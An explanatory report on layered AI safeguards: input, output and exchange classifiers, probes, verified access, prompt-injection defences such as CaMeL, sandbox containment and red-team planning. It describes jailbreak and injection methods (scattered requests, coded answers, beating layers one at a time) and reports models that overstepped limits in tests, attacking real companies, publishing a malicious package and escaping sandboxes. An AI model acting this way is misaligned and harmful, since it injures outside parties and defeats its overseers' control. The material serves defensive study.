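Users of a hosted model cannot change its weights or remove the filters around it, so its developer can combine several safeguards and keep control of them all. With this approach, called defence in depth, an attacker who gets past one safeguard still has to get past the others. After a researcher published an apparent jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the company told SecurityWeek that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse.

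### What each layer can detect

An *input classifier* checks the prompt before the model answers. It can stop an obviously forbidden request, but one scattered through a long document may look harmless. An *output classifier* checks the answer, so it can catch forbidden material however the user asked for it. Developers may run it while the model is still writing to avoid making users wait, but a user may then read the start of a harmful answer before the classifier cuts it off.

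A *probe* is a small formula that scores the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic argues that these numbers are harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final answer. A probe works only on the model it was trained for, so developers must train a new probe for each new model.

*Monitoring of reasoning* means having another program read the model's chain of thought. This may reveal that the model has decoded a disguised request, as in OpenAI's cipher example, although Ri and colleagues' results suggest that the text often adds little. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that developers who use this method to detect misaligned models may end up training models to obscure their reasoning.

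*Account-level limits* use a customer's history as well as the current exchange. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic removes users who persistently try to jailbreak Claude. A banned user can open another account, so developers also look for suspicious patterns across many accounts.

### Training classifiers from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an input classifier and an output classifier that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them in four steps:

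1. Researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It allows recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas.
2. With Claude's help, they generated a large number of prompts and answers of each kind.
3. They added translations and versions written in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. They trained the classifiers on all this material, together with harmless queries from a contractor, which help to prevent false alarms.

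This constitution is much narrower than the one that describes how Claude should behave. When a new kind of attack appears, the developer can edit its rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without first collecting real requests for help with weapons.

Anthropic first tested a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power to be practical.

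Anthropic then tested an improved version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, or about 440 prompts. They required 23.7 per cent more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could have been due to chance.

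In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Four participants succeeded over the next two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service would be, because an automatic grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

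### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found two ways past these classifiers in further tests. They could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 per cent on a difficult science test, but only 32 and 49 per cent under two of these attacks. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's performance less.

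Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. An answer full of code words may look harmless by itself, but the question often reveals what they stand for. In red teaming, the exchange classifier had less than half as many serious failures per attempt as a rebuilt version of the 2025 system. It cost 50 per cent more to run because a larger model checked every answer.

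### A cheap first stage

To reduce this cost, the researchers put a cheaper check first and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. If *c₁* is the cost of the first check, *c₂* the cost of the second and *e* the share of exchanges that the first check passes on, then:

average cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

In the first version, a small classifier costing about a third as much as the large one passed about 10 per cent of exchanges on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times that of the large classifier, and the small classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of it. The researchers then replaced the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing because it uses numbers the model has already computed. The probe passed on 5.5 per cent of real traffic, cutting the average cost to about 0.055 times that of the large classifier, an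 eighth of the earlier figure. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The first-stage probe does not refuse anything, so it can be oversensitive without inconveniencing users. In the example service, it would send 550,000 exchanges a day to the second stage, which would block about 5,000 of them. The probe has to flag exchanges readily because the second stage never receives the attacks that the probe misses.

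At each token, the probe computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations with learned weights. During training, the researchers averaged this score over 16 consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. Each training example had a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange. But a harmful exchange may begin with a harmless introduction, and a probe that learned to flag such introductions would raise many false alarms. The researchers therefore weighted the error at each position *t* in proportion to exp(zₜ), where zₜ is the averaged score. Positions with low scores, such as harmless introductions, then add very little to the total error, while a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

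For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's. On a collection of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, a probe combined with a classifier stopped more attacks than two classifiers combined, because the probe's errors overlapped less with the classifier's than a second classifier's did.

The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

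| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. The tests show that it uses much less compute than the other designs, but they are weak evidence that it is stronger. If it were only as strong as the pair of classifiers above it in the table, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time, assuming each attempt was independent. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks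 for that pair, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The fall in refusals from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent in 2026 also overstates the new design's effect. When the researchers rebuilt the 2025 design, it refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic. The two figures also measure different things, since 0.38 per cent is the increase in refusals in a small sample and 0.05 per cent is the share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the system flagged over a month.

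### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Misuse is so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly blocks innocent people. In the example service, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent means about 5,000 wrongly blocked exchanges a day. If the classifiers also catch 90 of the 100 serious attempts, then:

share of blocks that are correct = 90 ÷ (90 + 5,000) = 1.8 per cent

Catching all 100 attempts would raise the share of blocks that are correct to only 2 per cent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 3.5 per cent. A false-alarm rate of 0.38 per cent would produce 38,000 false alarms a day, and only about one block in 420 would be correct.

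A single block is therefore a poor reason to ban someone. Checking all 5,000 daily blocks by hand, at five minutes each, would take more than 400 hours of work a day. Repeated blocks are better evidence, but false alarms are concentrated among people whose work resembles misuse. Suppose biologists send 10,000 of the service's 10 million daily exchanges and get half of the false alarms. A quarter of their exchanges would be wrongly blocked, even though the false alarm rate across all users would still be 0.05 per cent.

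A developer can catch more attacks by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the range of requests that classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may unlock only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It reported in June 2026 that testers, including the US and UK governments, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, while many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

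The same trade-off appeared when Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also flags routine coding and debugging more often. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the new classifier may have prevented little harm in this case.

### When layers fail together

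Suppose a system has three layers that each let through 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets through all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of attacks use a trick that defeats all three layers, while the layers remain independent for the rest:

share that gets through = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 5.1 per cent

This is a common-cause failure, and it lets about 50 times as many attacks succeed as in the first calculation. A fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, because the 5 per cent of attacks that use the trick would still get through. If the developer instead changed one of the three layers to stop 90 per cent of those attacks, only about 0.6 per cent of all attacks would succeed.

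Layers are likely to share weaknesses if the developer builds them from similar models and trains them on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of two classifiers were more correlated than those of a probe and a classifier. But even the probe and the classifier learned from the same kind of data, so both may miss a danger that the written rules leave out.

Researchers disagree about whether an output classifier should also receive the user's prompt. Cunningham and colleagues include it because some disguised answers make no sense without it. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), a study of layered defences by FAR.AI and others, leaves it out because text in the prompt that fools the input classifier might also fool the output classifier. A developer could run both kinds of output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose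 the simpler system.

### When an attacker can beat the layers one at a time

The figure of 0.1 per cent also assumes that an attacker has to beat all three layers in the same attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the attacker needs an average of 1/*p* attempts:

- all three layers at once: 1 ÷ 0.001 = 1,000 attempts
- one layer at a time: 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts

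The second figure applies if the attacker can tell which layer blocked an attempt, and if the method that defeated one layer still works while the attacker tries to defeat the next. McKenzie and colleagues showed that such a staged attack could succeed on 71 per cent of clearly harmful requests against defences that had completely stopped a leading conventional attack.

Developers should make refusals from a classifier look the same as refusals from the model. The system should also run every check even after one has blocked the request, because a faster refusal could reveal which layer was responsible. Attackers can also practise on a similar system of their own, so developers should not publish their safeguard models or closely similar ones.

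Hiding the reason for a refusal makes the service worse for honest users. Anthropic designed its Fable models to switch visibly to a less capable model when a classifier blocks a request. A biologist can then see why the answer is worse and apply for fewer restrictions, but an attacker also learns that a classifier blocked the request. The case for hiding the reason is stronger for the most serious requests, which few users make for a legitimate purpose.

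Account limits make repeated attempts more expensive. If the example service closes an account after ten blocks, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts uses up about 100 accounts, while one who needs 30 uses up about three. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers with 660,000 queries, costing about $330, and for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 with 800,000 queries, costing about $210. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans, but an ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags. A real attacker would therefore also need many new accounts, which would raise the cost above that of the queries alone.

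### Blocking when a check fails

A safeguard can also fail because it is not running. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a large failure of this kind. From May 2025 to April 2026, an internal setting disabled the filters that block biological-weapons requests on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that one of these vendors could probably have hired someone seeking to build a weapon.

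The same setting switched off the recording of flagged exchanges. This was a common-cause failure: one mistake disabled both the safeguard and the records that would have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red teaming. This is fairly reassuring about what the contractors did, but the finding depends on one model's judgement, and Anthropic could check only because it still had the raw transcripts.

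Denial by default would have limited this failure, because each request would have needed confirmation that every required check had run and approved it. But a broken classifier can then stop the whole service. A developer can reduce the disruption by sending requests to a less capable model until the classifier works again, as Anthropic already does with many blocked requests. It can also send known forbidden prompts through every route into the model each day, including those for staff and contractors, and investigate if any get an answer.

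### Access for verified scientists

Scientists often need the same knowledge as people who want to build weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. It judged this better than delaying the whole model's release by weeks or months.

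In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for the biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's tests, this reduced redirected queries by about 85 per cent. Users could ask Fable 5 about their symptoms and laboratory results with far fewer interruptions. But the model still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

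Better classifiers cannot solve this problem completely, because they cannot tell a nurse from a poisoner. Anthropic says that legitimate and harmful uses of high-risk cybersecurity techniques differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Developers therefore offer *verified access*, in which they check who a customer is and then relax some of the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only to vetted cybersecurity and life-science professionals.

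Verification reduces the share of askers who mean harm. If it cuts that share from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the harm from helping a malicious asker must exceed 99,999 times the benefit to each honest one, rather than 999 times, before the earlier rule justifies refusing everyone. It might then be right to answer many questions about viruses or toxins, but it would still be wrong to coach someone on a biological weapon.

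OpenAI has similar programmes. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to describe their organisation and how they plan to use the models. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a specialised model that has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September.

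Such programmes favour established institutions. OpenAI's special access programme requires a service agreement, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of US organisations. An independent researcher or a small laboratory abroad may have an equally good reason to request access but find that reason harder to prove.

Verified accounts are also valuable to attackers, who may steal one or recruit someone who already has access. When Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, it checked their information security as well as whether their organisations were legitimate. A developer can also limit the damage from a misused account by relaxing only the restrictions that interfere with a customer's work. Participants in Anthropic's life-sciences programme, for example, get safeguards suited to professional research, and all other safeguards stay in place.

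## Limiting what an AI agent can reach and do

Classifiers and verified accounts mainly control what a model tells its users. An agent can also send email, delete files and spend money, and a stranger can misdirect it through a message it reads. Developers therefore need to limit the damage an agent can do when it takes the wrong action, whether the cause is an attacker or the model itself.

### The confused deputy

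In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates source code) that had permission to write to the directory holding a computer's billing files. A user told the compiler to put its output there, and it overwrote the billing records. SC Media explains that the compiler was working, but did not distinguish its own authority from the user's. Security engineers call such a program a *confused deputy*.

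An AI agent that reads text from strangers while holding its user's permissions can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its permissions on an attacker's behalf. The security firm Bishop Fox describes a case from June 2025 in which a crafted email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to retrieve and send out confidential information that the attacker could not access directly.

Hardy's problem can be fixed fairly simply by making the user supply permission to write to a file along with its name. A language model is harder to fix because it receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream while treating another part only as data.

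Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three, an attacker can use instructions in the untrusted content to make the agent send out private data. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, although an agent without external communication could still delete the user's files.

### Resisting injections or limiting their effects

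Some defences are meant to stop the agent from obeying injected instructions. Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over text it finds, or add a filter that removes anything resembling an instruction. Other defences are designed on the assumption that some injections will work, and restrict what the agent can do afterwards.

Newer models resist familiar attacks well. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks with email, banking, chat and travel tools, while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran four recent models on AgentDojo's tasks for Slack, a workplace chat service. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, even with the security policies switched off. But the attacks were fixed texts that anyone could have studied. Zhou and colleagues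 note that an automated attacker built by OpenAI consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. They had a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks but only 72 per cent of the rewritten ones. PIGuard and a similar filter also removed so much harmless text that they cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half.

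The filters performed worst when users gave the agent the most discretion. Rewritten attacks got past PIGuard 17 per cent of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, but 54 per cent of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a page or file called for. If the user asks for everything on a to-do list to be done, a planted task looks like any other item and has no suspicious wording for a filter to find. Three defences that restricted the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11 per cent for every kind of request.

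Willison argues that a filter which catches 99 per cent of attacks fails by the standards of application security, because attackers look for the other 1 per cent. Suppose an attacker sends prompt injections to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and a filter stops 99 per cent of them. About 100 assistants will obey, and the harm to their users will depend on those assistants' permissions.

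### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design for agents that read untrusted text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, one that controls the tools and one that reads the text. Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about a meeting:

1. A *privileged model* reads the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder. This model never sees the email.
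2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it.
3. A *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. It sends the reminder if the user's policy already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user to approve it.

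If the email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards mail. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning an address other than Bob's. Willison's original proposal had this weakness, and DeepMind added the labels and policies to fix it. The labels and policies also deal with Hardy's problem, since permission to act now depends on where the data came from as well as what the agent can do.

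### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents in which one agent divides the work among several specialists. They ran 949 attacks against each of five models. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent succeeded when every agent used it. They had configured no policies, so the reduction came from the fixed plan.

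CaMeL mainly helped two older models. It cut the attack success rate from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent on GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 to 0.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. In the few attacks that still succeeded, one agent had copied text from an outside source into its instructions to a second agent, which treated the text as a request from its user. Sending such text through a separate data channel stopped all of these remaining attacks.

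A fixed plan gives less protection against false information than against injected commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that planted misleading data instead of commands. CaMeL without policies reduced their success rate from 49.1 to 25.0 per cent. Adding policies lowered it only to 23.1 per cent, because the software lost some labels when the quarantined model extracted data. A stricter version stopped every attack, but complete policies would be much harder to write for a real workplace than for a benchmark.

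These policies also block a lot of legitimate work. According to Zhou and colleagues, CaMeL completed 13 to 17 of the 21 ordinary Slack tasks without policies, depending on the model, and only 4 to 6 with them. Even without policies, CaMeL fails at tasks where the agent must read something before it can know what to do. For example, it can plan to pay a bill whose amount is in a file, but it cannot plan to do everything on a to-do list it has not seen. It can also follow only the branches in its program, so it cannot change course as an ordinary agent can when a tool returns something unexpected. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

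Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are especially hard to plan for. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for events such as a cookie notice covering the page. The average plan needed about 40 branches, compared with four in AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still place a fake cookie notice in an advertisement to lead the agent down a planned branch to a malicious site.

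Zhou and colleagues propose a less rigid design, in which the agent may read data before deciding what to do but loses privileges when it reads something untrusted. With policies enforced, the agent completed about twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL. The researchers then simulated the worst case by making the part of the agent that read an injection carry it out. None of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with the policies on, while up to 42 per cent succeeded with them off. This result is stronger evidence than a low attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, because it does not depend on how persuasive the injections were. However, the agents completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks under attack with the policies on, compared with 494 to 558 with them off.

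### Reducing an email assistant's permissions

Many assistants do not need to handle open-ended requests, so a developer can limit them with less effort by removing permissions. Suppose an assistant summarises a user's new mail each morning and adds proposed meetings to the calendar. Its developer has given it the same kinds of access as the office agents in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests. The table applies the principle of least privilege to this assistant.

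| Permission | What an injected instruction could do with it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Read and search all mail | Find old contracts or private messages | Allow only mail from the past day |
| Send mail | Send private data to the attacker, or defraud the user's contacts | Remove |
| Delete mail | Destroy records or hide a warning | Remove |
| Read the calendar | Learn where the user will be | Allow only the next two weeks |
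| Create events | Add a false meeting, or put private text in an invitation to the attacker | Allow only events without guests |
| Cancel and move events | Make the user miss a meeting | Remove |
| Search and read stored files | Find confidential documents | Remove |
| Create, share and delete files | Share a document with the attacker, or destroy it | Remove |

With the original permissions, one hidden instruction could make the assistant find a contract and email it to a stranger. The assistant with reduced permissions cannot open stored files or send messages. The developer should also stop the app that displays the summary from loading remote images, because an image request can carry private text to an attacker's server.

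An injection can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the assistant leave out a warning from the bank or report that a supplier has a new account number. CaMeL would not prevent this either, since a fixed plan to summarise the mail still passes on whatever the quarantined model writes. But the attacker now needs the user to act on the false information. Showing each item's sender and a link to the original message gives the user a chance to notice the error.

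The user may later want the assistant to answer mail. Allowing it to reply only to the person who wrote each message doesn't rule out leaks, because that person may be the attacker. Bishop Fox describes a 2024 case in which an agent monitoring a mailing list received a malicious prompt and sent confidential data back to the sender. Starting a new agent for each conversation and letting it read nothing else would be safer, because it would have little information that the sender lacks. The assistant could also ask the user to approve every reply, but Willison warns that people who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything.

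### When the model oversteps without an attacker

Access restrictions also matter when nobody has attacked the agent. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They went on to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet.

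Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that occurred during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. The models were also running without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, since the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

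- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It obtained login details and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs its written reasoning acknowledged that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python programming language. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
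- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic first described these incidents as mainly operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. When Anthropic reran the research model's episode from earlier points, the model usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

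In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Training probably helped, but 30 per cent is far too high for a developer to rely on the model to avoid such actions. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

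Other developers had similar failures. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers deliberately gave it internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the model did not escape its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and the Institute found no real-world harm.

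### How containment failures come to light

Nobody noticed Anthropic's incidents while they were happening. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not detected the intrusions. Its first search also missed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for an independent review.

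It then searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude's review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A search like this can help establish what happened, but in the January case it came about seven months too late to prevent any harm.

An early warning sign is that an agent cannot finish its task by the intended route. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target before it attacked the real company, and the research model began looking online after failing to reach its own target. In a milder example, a model used internally at OpenAI noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, then started logging into other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees.

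A model's explanation of its actions is less reliable than a record of them. One of Anthropic's monitors, which read the models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Network logs would have shown connections to outside addresses whatever the model wrote. In Anthropic's later tests, monitors that can block an action before it runs reliably caught this behaviour.

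### What the developers changed

In August 2026, OpenAI moved programs that run untrusted code into stronger sandboxes and, as SecurityWeek reports, divided its networks so that a compromised job could not reach the internet or internal systems. A new rule, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, gave staff 30 minutes to confirm that an alert was a false alarm before the company stopped the process. In another lapse, a research model gained limited internet access despite these measures, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

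*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the company's current safeguards. Frontier training has no live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

A fast halt is useful only if someone orders it quickly. An agent that acts every five seconds would take seven more actions in 35 seconds, but 360 if staff spent half an hour investigating an alert. When Anthropic's new classifier detects an escape attempt, it avoids this delay by blocking the action and ending the task, and it alerts a person.

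Anthropic also paused some tests and training environments, a few of which were still waiting for review or better monitoring at the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow a set of practices that it also applies to its own cyber evaluations.

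### What a containment check should verify

A statement that an environment has no internet access is no substitute for testing it. Anthropic's practices and the incidents suggest that a check should establish the following:

1. **Every route out is closed.** Before each evaluation, testers try to reach outside addresses from inside the environment, including through package installers and other supporting services. The only open connection should lead to the model itself.
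2. **The environment holds no useful keys.** If the model does get out, it should not find credentials that work elsewhere. Anthropic asks testers to keep even the keys to the model's own programming interface outside.
3. **The model cannot break out when it tries.** Under close supervision, testers ask the model to look for an escape and to stop and report if it finds one. They do this without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox.
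4. **The task is possible.** The target is running, and the model can reach the goal without leaving the permitted area. Testers should also make sure that no fictional target shares its name with a real organisation.
5. **The prompt sets limits.** It should instruct the model not to use the internet. Telling the model that there is no internet gives it a reason to treat any real system it finds as part of the exercise.
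6. **The alarm and the halt work.** Testers trigger a harmless violation, such as a request to an outside address they own, and time how long the system takes to detect it and stop the run.

Passing these checks would probably have prevented the four Claude incidents, which all depended on an open connection. It might not have prevented OpenAI's, because a model can find a flaw that the testers missed. A second sandbox and a divided network help in that case, since the model then needs more than one flaw to reach an outside system.

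Some agents need the internet, so developers cannot isolate them completely, but developers can allow only the sites and actions the task requires and block everything else by default. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

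## Testing the safeguards by attacking them

A containment check covers only faults that somebody has already thought of. Developers use red teaming to look for the others. Computer security teams have done this for decades, but AI developers took it up much later and have fewer settled rules for it.

### Red teams in computer security

A conventional red team starts from a threat model and imitates a particular kind of adversary. Before testing, the team and the system's owner agree on *rules of engagement*, which set out what the team may attack and how. The team discloses any flaws it finds through an established process.

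*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 69 papers on such teams and 99 on AI red teams. All the AI papers, and none of the others, described attacks on an AI component. But the AI papers left out several stages that are routine in computer security, including the preparations before a test and a systematic scan for weak points. Clear rules of engagement, which are part of those preparations, might have prevented the misunderstanding about internet access that led to Claude attacking real companies.

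Sinha and colleagues want AI and computer security testing teams to merge, because an attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it. Others would keep AI testing separate, with its own bounties and reporting centres, because they fear that the habits of computer security will hold back a field that is still changing fast. Attackers' willingness to use either route is a good reason to test the whole system together, but it doesn't determine who should handle the reports.

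Programmers can often fix a flaw in ordinary software with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Blocking one successful prompt may leave similar prompts working, so Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting the class of attack separately from each example of it. Ordinary computer systems also have a few unfixable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. For these, the industry patches known attacks where it can and adds safeguards that make new ones harder to carry out.

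### Planning the test

Before starting, a red team should decide what counts as failure, what kind of attacker to imitate, whether it may adapt its attacks to the defence, how to grade the answers and when to stop.

Testers use the threat model to define failure, but they also need a way to rank the failures they find. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, the research organisation that tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he describes reporting serious jailbreaks to developers. One treated such a finding as top priority, while another replied that it was "not on our roadmap". Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a common scale. It grades jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy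 they are to use, much as computer security specialists already rate software flaws.

The threat model also defines the attacker's skill, access and budget, but testers rarely have as much time as the adversary they imitate. A team cannot spend six months attacking the example service before every release. Experts, automated tools and a description of the classifiers can make up for some of the missing time. Testers can also work faster if the developer exempts their accounts from bans, but part of the test should still use ordinary accounts to check whether the bans work.

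A real attacker who meets a refusal tries something else, and testers need the freedom to do the same. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had broken 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their designers' own tests. The length of the conversation also matters. In *proprietary problems* (2026), Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in one message with attacks spread over several. The two success rates differed by 55 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and by 35 points in the opposite direction for Amazon's Nova Lite, so neither test can replace the other.

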